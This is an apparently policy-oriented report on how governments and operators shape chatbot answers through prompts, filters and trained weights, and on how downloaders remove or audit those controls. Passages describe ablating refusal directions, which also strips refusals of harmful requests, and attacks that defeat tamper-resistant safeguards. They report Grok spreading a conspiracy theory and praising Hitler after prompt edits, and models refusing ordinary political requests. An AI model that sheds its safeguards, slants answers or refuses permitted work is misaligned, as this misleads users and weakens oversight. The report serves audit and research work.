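| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The gap was specific to these requests. For both groups, models declined to give opinions 41% of the time and refused requests about violence more than 90% of the time.

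The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. In *An Export We Don't Want*, board member Suzor thinks inadequate checking by the companies could explain much of the pattern without any deliberate censorship. Some details support this. Google's two models differed completely, which would be odd if Google had decided to protect these leaders. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate although it is a free country, so the refusals don't simply follow national laws.

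The models' own explanations didn't help identify the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president, saying it made none about any political figure, but it made one every time about Donald Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, which doesn't apply to a user in Australia. When an auditor asks a chatbot why it refused, the answer is also generated text and may have nothing to do with the cause.

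General caution could also produce the gap. The flyer request was for a protest inside the country, where handing out flyers might lead to prison, and responses often mentioned this danger. Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks. The board could test this explanation by requesting a flyer for a protest outside the Thai embassy in Canberra, where the law protects protesters. If a model still refused, danger to the user would be a poor explanation.

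## What people who download the weights can remove

People who download a model's weights can run it without the system prompt, approved documents and filters, which normally stay on the operator's servers. An auditor can use such a copy to find out which layer produced an answer. The copy still contains every position that the developers trained into the model. If Velmark published its chatbot's weights, its keyword lists would have no effect on the copies, but a few hundred training examples about the Orren Valley would affect all of them.

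The downloaded copy of a model isn't always less restricted, though. China Media Project put the same questions to Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking on its international website and on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where it had no web search. On Hugging Face, the answers about Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom closely followed the Chinese government's line. On the website, some of the answers were balanced and used sources such as Human Rights Watch. China Media Project thinks web search probably explains the difference, though Moonshot may also have trained the website's version further. The software around a model can loosen its answers as well as restrict them, and people who download only the weights lose both effects.

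### What came with Sarvam's weights

In March 2026 Sarvam AI published the weights of the 105B model behind Indus, and of a smaller 30B model, on Hugging Face and on AI Kosh, the Indian government's AI repository. Both have an Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including for profit.

The download could in principle have included the instructions about national pride and foreign NGOs. A downloaded model usually comes with a chat template, a small file that specifies where the software should put the marker tokens around each speaker's text. A developer can write a default system prompt into this file, and people who never open it would then run the model with that prompt without knowing.

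Sarvam seems to have kept the Indus instructions on its own servers rather than including them in the files people download. Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, a compressed copy of the larger model, comes with sample requests that contain a user's question but no system prompt. Sarvam AI's *sarvam-30b-gguf*, a version that runs on home computers, suggests one generic line about being a helpful assistant. *Sarvam-30B — IQ2_M GGUF (Indic Calibrated)*, by a user called deepak-p-yadav, gives a template for the smaller model that leaves the system prompt empty unless someone fills it in. This evidence is indirect, and the last page also gives a second format that doesn't match the first. Anyone who has downloaded the model can check by opening the template file.

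The weights Sarvam released reflect its safety training on India-specific risks, whatever positions that training contains, and Sarvam can't withdraw them. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B (Deprecated)* lists the hosted version of the smaller model as deprecated, but the weights are still on Hugging Face, where an account called matrixdose has posted a copy under the same licence.

### R1 1776

The best-known attempt to remove a state's positions from a model came from Perplexity AI, an American AI search company. In February 2025, about four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Perplexity published a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to the There's AI For That directory entry *R1 1776*, which repeats the company's figures, Perplexity identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors and collected about 40,000 questions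 in several languages. It then trained R1 further on answers that included the reasoning.

*R1 1776*, the page Perplexity AI published with the weights, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in which people and AI models judged whether the answers were evasive or sanitised. Perplexity also reports that the new model did as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning. The company doesn't seem to have published the computing cost, but a training set of 40,000 questions is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining.

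Perplexity's result didn't hold for every copy. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. Their software started from one sensitive topic, used the model to find related ones, and checked which of them the model refused. A compressed copy, with each weight stored in 8 bits, refused ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, while the original copy, with 16 bits per weight, refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running the compressed version, so its customers got more censorship than the company had measured. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

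The likely cause is rounding. Suppose a weight in R1 is 0.500 and Perplexity's training moves it to 0.503. If the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.01, both become 0.50 and the change is lost. Light retraining consists mostly of small changes like this, spread over billions of weights. If Velmark trained its position lightly into a foreign model and a contractor later compressed the model to save money, the chatbot might likewise go back to calling the valley disputed.

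Rager and colleagues looked mainly for refusals, so the clean result for the original copy doesn't cover slanted answers. China Media Project looked for slant in models that developers had tried to retrain or "de-censor", and found that none of the attempts had removed all of it. Some models reverted to slanted answers when a question contained a typing error. Malaysia's NurAI gave a balanced answer in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the testers added a stray apostrophe to "its", its answer was that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that retraining changes the answers to questions the developers anticipated without removing the old answers from the model.

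### Knowledge that a model withholds

Researchers can measure how much of the old answer is left. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion weights. They wrote 90 questions on 12 topics that Chinese developers censor, favouring questions that the larger model often answered falsely over those it always refused. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to generate more than 1,500 reference facts and a Google model to check them. They then asked each question ten times and counted the facts that the ten answers got right more often than wrong.

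The smaller model gave 26% of the facts. After the team trained it on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it gave 73%. The training examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Examples written by the censored models generally worked better than those written by a Western model, so the facts didn't come from the Western model either. A user who asks only once will get fewer than 73% of the facts.

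Training on ordinary chat examples, with no special emphasis on honesty, also made the answers more truthful, but training on the same questions with answers from a DeepSeek model made them less truthful. A company in Velmark that trained the national model to handle customer complaints might therefore weaken the official line by accident.

When the team presented a Qwen model's answer as if another model had written it, the Qwen model classified it as truthful or untruthful almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini. Methods that needed no training also made three much larger Chinese models more truthful. But no method removed all the false answers in any model.

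In *Steering the CensorShip* (April 2025), Cyberey and Evans looked inside the models instead. They gave 1,455 politically sensitive questions to three small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The models skipped their written reasoning on 60% to 75% of these questions, but on no more than about 5% of harmful requests such as help with crimes. They refused 25% to 44% of the sensitive questions, and many of the other answers given without reasoning followed the Chinese government's line. Naseh and colleagues found far less censorship in such models, but the teams used different questions and criteria, and small differences in the chat template can also affect whether such a model reasons before it answers.

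Cyberey and Evans found one direction in the models' hidden states linked to refusing and another linked to skipping the reasoning. When they weakened the reasoning-skipping direction in the 7-billion-weight model, it was more likely to reason first, and it answered questions it had previously deflected, such as why the Tiananmen protests are taboo in China. They give examples but no overall rate of accurate answers, and their main results don't cover side effects on skills such as mathematics.

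Their Taiwan example complicates the idea of a hidden true answer. As the researchers changed the model more strongly, its answers went from stating Beijing's position to discussing the dispute, and then to recognising Taiwan as an independent nation. Someone who does this to Velmark's model has to decide where to stop, and could choose the point where its answers match Tasnia's position.

A downloader who weakens the direction linked to refusal to get answers about politics may also get a model that helps with fraud. In eight ordinary chat models, this method cut the average probability of refusing a set of harmful requests from 66–97% to 2–16%. Removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove slant. According to China Media Project, versions of DeepSeek's models that other developers had altered to stop refusing still followed the party's framing.

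### Knowledge that a model never learned

All these methods depend on the model having learned the facts. If Velmark's model was trained on thousands of pages that call the valley disputed, a little more training can restore that answer. If developers remove those pages before pretraining, a downloader would have to teach the model the missing material, which takes far more text than teaching it to stop withholding something.

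The best evidence for this concerns dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The models substantially resisted relearning this knowledge, even after up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

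Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 7,000 times less computing. The effect grew with model size, which suggests that filtering could also work for the much larger models that governments want.

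A state would find it harder to use this method on its history. Velmark can filter only if it pretrains its own model, as Sarvam and the makers of Apertus did. If it starts from Qwen or Llama, the model has already been trained on text about the dispute. A border dispute also turns up in more places than weapons research does, including atlases, travel guides and football reports. Removing every trace would also remove a lot of ordinary knowledge, and Velmark's own diplomats would get a chatbot that couldn't explain Tasnia's claim. The model may also make up facts to fill the gaps, as Qwen3-8B may have done in Frank's experiment.

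Filtering also does little against someone who gives the model the missing facts. O'Brien's team found that the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in their input, for example from a search tool. A student with a local copy of Velmark's model could give it a Tasnian encyclopedia article and ask for a summary. That is far cheaper than retraining the model.

Developers have also tried to make a model's training hard to undo. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated attempts to retrain a model while they trained it, and reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues, in a paper at the ICLR conference in 2025, tested this and a similar defence and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. Such a defence has to withstand every kind of retraining,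 because someone with the weights can keep trying until one works. No one seems to have tested one on political positions. It would also make a national model harder for local companies to adapt, and letting them adapt it is one of the main reasons to publish it.

### Who does this, and who inherits the positions

Few people are likely to go to this trouble, partly because of the hardware required. The table compares four downloadable models. The monthly download figures come from different dates and can include automated downloads, so they aren't counts of users.

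| Copy | Approximate size | What it needs | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B, compressed by deepak-p-yadav | 10 GB | A computer with 16 GB of memory | Not tracked |
| Sarvam-30B, compressed by Sarvam | 20 GB | A well-equipped laptop or a GPU | 480 |
| Sarvam-105B, compressed by Sarvam | 105 GB | Two data-centre GPUs | 1,399 |
| R1 1776, full size | 1,340 GB | Many data-centre GPUs | 57,030 |

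The smallest copy fits on an ordinary computer but is slow and somewhat less accurate. deepak-p-yadav reports 6 to 8 tokens a second without a GPU, and the model usually writes 500 to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. At 7 tokens a second, the answer takes one to five minutes to begin. People can use Indus on a phone, and the number of officials in Maharashtra who were due to use it is alone larger than the number of downloads of the compressed 105B model in a month.

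One person can remove a position from a model and post the result for everyone, so the number of people who do this work matters less than the download figures suggest. China Media Project reports that the second-most-downloaded model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a version altered to stop it refusing requests. Any student who could run the original could run that copy instead. A student who only wants an independent account of the valley could also download an unrelated foreign model, so the main reason to alter Velmark's model would be that it writes better Velmarian.

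Modified models probably reach users through companies more often than through dissidents, and companies tend to pass on the original model's positions instead of removing them. Developers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to build more than 2,800 models in October and November 2025. The Japanese company Abeja built on a Qwen2.5 model and inherited other positions besides its view of the Senkaku Islands. When asked in Japanese about Xinjiang, Abeja's model once answered in Chinese that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. China Media Project found similar patterns in models that companies in California and Germany had built on DeepSeek.

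A base model might also pass on its way of deflecting questions to models built on it. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When asked in English about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, the model gave the facts. In Arabic, it called the same information unreliable and said that any allegations needed objective investigation, in language that China Media Project compares to the Chinese government's. The university may have trained the model to answer this way, so it isn't clear how much came from Alibaba.

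Companies that build products on downloaded models often don't know what slant they have inherited, and their customers know even less. Many Chinese developers use licences that don't require a product to name its base model. Removing a slant also takes money and a knowledge of Chinese politics that most developers lack. China Media Project argues that the European Union's AI Act further discourages retraining, because a company that substantially retrains a model takes on heavier legal duties than one that uses it unchanged. A government that wants foreigners to hear its account of a subject would therefore do better to train that account into a good free model than to write it into a system prompt.

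### What a state can do about removal

The surest way to stop people from removing the controls is to keep the weights private, as Zetrix does with NurAI and Alibaba does with Qwen3 Max. All users then go through the operator's filters. But the state gives up the free work of outside developers and has to pay for the computing behind every answer. Outside researchers can no longer run the model without its system prompt and filters, which some governments might count as an advantage. Private weights can also leak. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later.

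A licence could allow downloads but forbid removing the official positions. Companies and public bodies mostly obey licences, as the SEA-LION team did with the first LLaMA, but an anonymous person who uploads an altered copy has much less to fear from breaking one. If Velmark had already released a model under the Apache licence, as Sarvam did, it couldn't withdraw those rights from people who keep to the terms, so a stricter licence would apply only to later models.

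Controls on the device are the remaining option. China's rule that phones must check a model's answers can work because the regulator knows which company sold the phone or the service. The rule doesn't cover a person who runs a downloaded file with open-source software on a desktop computer, where there is no operator to hold responsible. Velmark could block Hugging Face and order app stores to remove such software, which would stop most casual users. But the smallest copy of Sarvam's model takes up about 10 GB, and one person with a foreign connection could bring it home on a memory stick.

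## Who can see the rules and how quickly they can be changed

Most people use the official app rather than downloading the model, so they depend on the app's operator to tell them which rules shape the answers and when those rules change.

A system prompt is ordinary text, so an operator can publish it or hide it, though a hidden prompt can leak, as Indus's did. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reports that most companies that develop models keep their prompts confidential, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to make attacks harder. Users notice a filter only when it blocks something, and they see only their own blocks. A weight change leaves no readable rule. Outsiders can test the weights if they are public, but otherwise they can only ask the app questions.

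A single user also can't tell whether the app treats other people differently. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six assistants. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk before asking their question. On abortion, Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with others, and Grok adapted its answers only to conservatives. Velmark's chatbot could likewise give the student and a foreign visitor different accounts of the valley without either of them knowing.

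### What changes when users see the instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It was instructed to persuade them with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no real difference (13.1 points), but the shift fell to 6.3 points when the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions.

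Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In the experiment, 98% to 99% of people knew this even without a label. They did not know the chatbot's instructions, and those who read them thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it. A government that wants to persuade its citizens therefore has a reason to hide its chatbot's prompt.

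The experiment used issues on which people had been easy to persuade, and each person had only one short conversation. A student who saw the same notice every day might stop reading it. The operator also chooses what the notice reports, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### OpenAI's rules for local versions

In February 2026 OpenAI published rules for adapting ChatGPT to individual countries. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, it must indicate in the answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It must also mark anything added.

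Under these rules, Velmark couldn't make ChatGPT call the valley simply Velmarian. If Velmark's law banned any mention of Tasnia's claim, the student would see a note that the answer omits information about competing claims because of that law. The student wouldn't learn what the claim was, but would know to look elsewhere. Baidu-Chat's users saw no such note when the page cut off an answer after one sentence.

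OpenAI makes these promises for products it offers directly to consumers. A shorter list of "red-line" principles covers every deployment, including those for governments, and rules out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and manipulation. The difference could matter in the United Arab Emirates. The global ChatGPT there would tell users when local law restricts an answer, according to Albergotti, but it isn't clear that the marking rule covers the planned government version, which might follow the monarchy's political line. A political line trained into the weights would also be hard to mark, because the model would produce it as an ordinary answer.

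There is little evidence yet of how the rules work in practice. The pilot OpenAI names is in Estonia, and *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026) puts it at nearly 20,000 students. According to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, Estonian scientists helped to build the school version around self-directed learning. This localises a teaching method and involves no disputed facts that could be omitted, so the pilot hardly tests the rule. Stanciuc describes a pilot in Abu Dhabi in which OpenAI's models check food import applications and officials can trace each assessment to the regulation behind it. This transparency is useful, but it serves officials checking paperwork rather than citizens asking about politics. No public example of a marked omission seems to exist.

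### What Grok's published prompts revealed

Grok is the best-documented case of a prompt changing a chatbot's public behaviour. After the February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump, someone edited the prompt for Grok on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to the xAI statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Grok then began to bring up the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated requests, including one about a picture of a dog.

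The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that by 16 May xAI had restored the previous prompt and called the edit unauthorised. The person responsible had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to tighten its reviews, set up round-the-clock monitoring and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated record of every change.

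The prompt edit may have affected Grok's answers on other subjects. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect, because the temporary prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts. xAI didn't confirm the link.

In early July xAI changed the prompt again. PolitiFact reports that xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Days later Grok praised Hitler. xAI withdrew the instruction for a time, then on 15 July brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

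Because the prompts were public, the *New York Times* could test them. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through the API under successive prompts. By 11 July the answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, while answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version without the public prompt was more neutral. The test shows how each prompt affects a model, but not necessarily what users saw at the time, since xAI may also have changed the weights. Nobody has run a similar test on the Indus prompt.

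The published prompt didn't explain all of Grok's behavior. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. Further training might explain the difference. In July, Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before answering a question on immigration, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that its official prompt contained no such instruction. According to an xAI note quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so searched for its maker's. xAI then edited the prompt to stop this.

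xAI blamed the antisemitic posts of July on outdated code outside the language model, which was live for 16 hours, according to a statement that *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces. If that is right, someone reading only the prompt could have missed the cause. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about how well such instructions control a model. They warn that regulators who inspect the text may get a false sense of control.

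### What the US government asks vendors to disclose

A July 2025 order by President Trump, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. This minimum list does not include the system prompt.

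An agency that wants more information can ask for the system prompts, the types of output that filters restrict and the results of bias tests. It can also ask about training outside the United States and about changes made to comply with another government's regulations. A vendor whose model is on file with China's regulator might have a lot to report about such changes. The office tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

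The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned this into a contract clause. On request, a contractor must provide enough information to describe its system prompts, but it need not hand over the text. It must give advance written notice of changes to the model or its moderation settings that are likely to affect accuracy or neutrality, recheck its compliance every year, and give the department tools to log and audit conversations. A vendor that fine-tunes another company's model must explain its changes if the department asks.

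All of this information goes to the government, not the public. If the department finds bias, it can require the contractor to correct it at no extra charge and can withhold payment, so the officials who judge neutrality gain some power over the answers. However, the neutrality principle exempts ideological judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user", so it restricts hidden slants more than open ones.

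### What it takes to change each layer

The table compares the work needed to change a position in each layer. The times are rough estimates, and the costs cover only computing, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

| What changes | Work | Time | Computing cost | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt line | Edit a text | Minutes | Almost none | Answers on all topics, since one line can affect unrelated ones |
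| The source list | Add or remove pages and index them | Minutes to hours | Small | Questions that relied on the old pages |
| A keyword | Edit a list | Minutes | Almost none | Past messages, to count new wrong blocks |
| A classifier's threshold | Change one number | Minutes | Almost none | Past messages, to count errors of both kinds |
| A classifier's categories | Relabel examples and retrain | Days to weeks | About $210 (the largest FanarGuard) | Each category, language and dialect |
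| A position in the weights | Write examples and fine-tune | Days to weeks | About $220 (Jupiter-N) to $1,140 (the Thai recipe) | Positions, safety, language and general skills |
| Broad knowledge in the weights | Collect text and continue pretraining | Months | About $230,000 (SEA-LION, 70 billion weights) | Everything |

Computing is often a small part of the bill. At Thomson Reuters, the final training run accounted for about 1% of the project's cost.

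Testing takes much the same effort whether an operator changes the system prompt, a filter or the weights. If a person needs a minute to grade an answer, grading 1,000 answers takes about 17 hours. An operator can edit a line of a system prompt in a minute, but testing the edit properly takes days. The May edit to Grok shows what can happen when someone skips the test.

Undoing a change to the weights can also be quick if the operator kept the old version. Suppose Velmark trains its position into the model in January, improves the model's Velmarian in March and its mathematics in June, and a court strikes the position down in September. The operator could load December's weights within hours, but would then have to repeat the March and June training or lose those improvements. It could instead try to train the position out of the current model, but some of it might remain, as happened with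 other retrained models. If the position were in a system prompt, the operator could delete that one line and keep the improvements.

### New rulings, governments and base models

If a court strikes down a line in a system prompt, it can check that the line has been removed, but the chatbot may still give the same answers because the same position may be in its weights or sources. An order about what the chatbot tells people, with a test to check compliance, would be harder to get around than an order about the prompt. No court could change the copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

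Rules about chatbots can also change with the government. The Department of Energy notes that two April 2025 memos on federal AI replaced the previous administration's, and the neutrality memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. A new government in Velmark could rewrite the system prompt on its first day, but changing the weights trained under its predecessor would take new examples, tests and money.

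If a new version of its foreign base model came out, Velmark could reuse its prompt, keywords and documents, though it would have to check whether the new model still followed them. It couldn't reuse the trained weights, because even a small LoRA correction fits only the model it was trained on. Velmark would need to train the new model on the same examples, so it should keep those examples as carefully as the weights.

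The operator may not control when the model is upgraded. Lu and colleagues point out that a government can buy a private copy of a commercial model, which won't change version unexpectedly, whereas an ordinary hosted service is less stable. Small tests may also miss the effects of an upgrade. Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. A test that only averaged the answers would have missed this change.

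### Is it good that a rule is easy to change?

Quick changes are useful when a chatbot gives a wrong answer. According to The Decoder, xAI quickly disabled the May edit, and a health ministry that found an error about a vaccine would want to correct it as quickly. If changes were slow, chatbots would also keep following a rule after a court had struck it down.

System prompts can be edited so quickly that one person was able to change what Grok told the public in the middle of the night. Users noticed because Grok brought up South Africa in a reply about a dog. An official in Velmark could add a line telling the chatbot to mention the governing party's achievements first, then delete it the day after an election. Without a saved history of the prompt, nobody could prove that the line had existed.

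Training a position into the weights takes more people, data and time than editing a prompt, so an official would find it harder to do alone overnight. This gives some protection against hasty changes, but not against a ministry that spends months training a position in secret. The result would also be harder for citizens to identify and for a later government to remove. For a position that a state openly holds, a published prompt with a complete history seems the better choice, because citizens can read it and reporters can rerun old versions.

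### Records and outside tests

A useful record of a system prompt includes every version, with the time, the editor, the approver and the reason for the change. If each answer included a version number, a user could show which rules applied to it. An operator that needed to keep a line secret for a while could publish a hash of it, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a character. When the operator later released the line, anyone could check that it matched the hash.

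The other layers need different records:

- **Sources:** dated copies of the collection, with every page added or removed and any changes to the ranking.
- **Filters:** the number of blocks in each category and the share that reviewers found to be mistaken. Publishing the keywords would help people evade them, but a court or ombudsman could see the list.
- **Weights:** a saved copy of each released version, with the training sets used and the test results before and after.

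Chinese rules already require some records of this kind, but mostly for the regulator.

Outsiders can check whether an operator's record is complete by looking for unannounced changes. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this. The tester asks a set of open questions several times each and saves the answers, then repeats this later. An embedding model turns every answer into a list of numbers, and software averages the lists for each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. The software then mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two new batches, and measures the similarity again. It does this many times. The result is

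p = (number of random splits with similarity no higher than the real one) / (number of random splits)

If nothing has changed, the real split should look like a random one. A p below 0.05 suggests that something has changed.

Kröger and Barkett tried this test on system prompts that made a model religious or gave it a belief in a conspiracy theory, which it was not to mention, and on Grok 4's real prompt. The test was right in 95% to 100% of cases. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the religious prompts, it caught 73 of 77 changes and raised one false alarm in the 23 cases without a change.

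False alarms add up when the test is repeated. At a threshold of 0.05, a weekly check on an unchanged chatbot has a 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A threshold of 0.001 cuts that to about 5%, but it requires several thousand random splits and may miss smaller changes. The test also can't identify which layer changed or in which political direction, so someone has to read the answers. To detect a slant present from the first batch, testers need matched questions about other countries.

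Detecting small weight changes may require a more sensitive method. Some services report the probabilities of the tokens they generate, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these can reveal even a single step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a low-cost method that users can apply without special access. Few outsiders monitor these services, partly because earlier methods cost too much.

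An ombudsman in Velmark could test the chatbot's answers every week and compare the dates of any changes with the operator's published change history. If the answers about the Orren Valley changed in a week with no entry, the operator would have to explain why.
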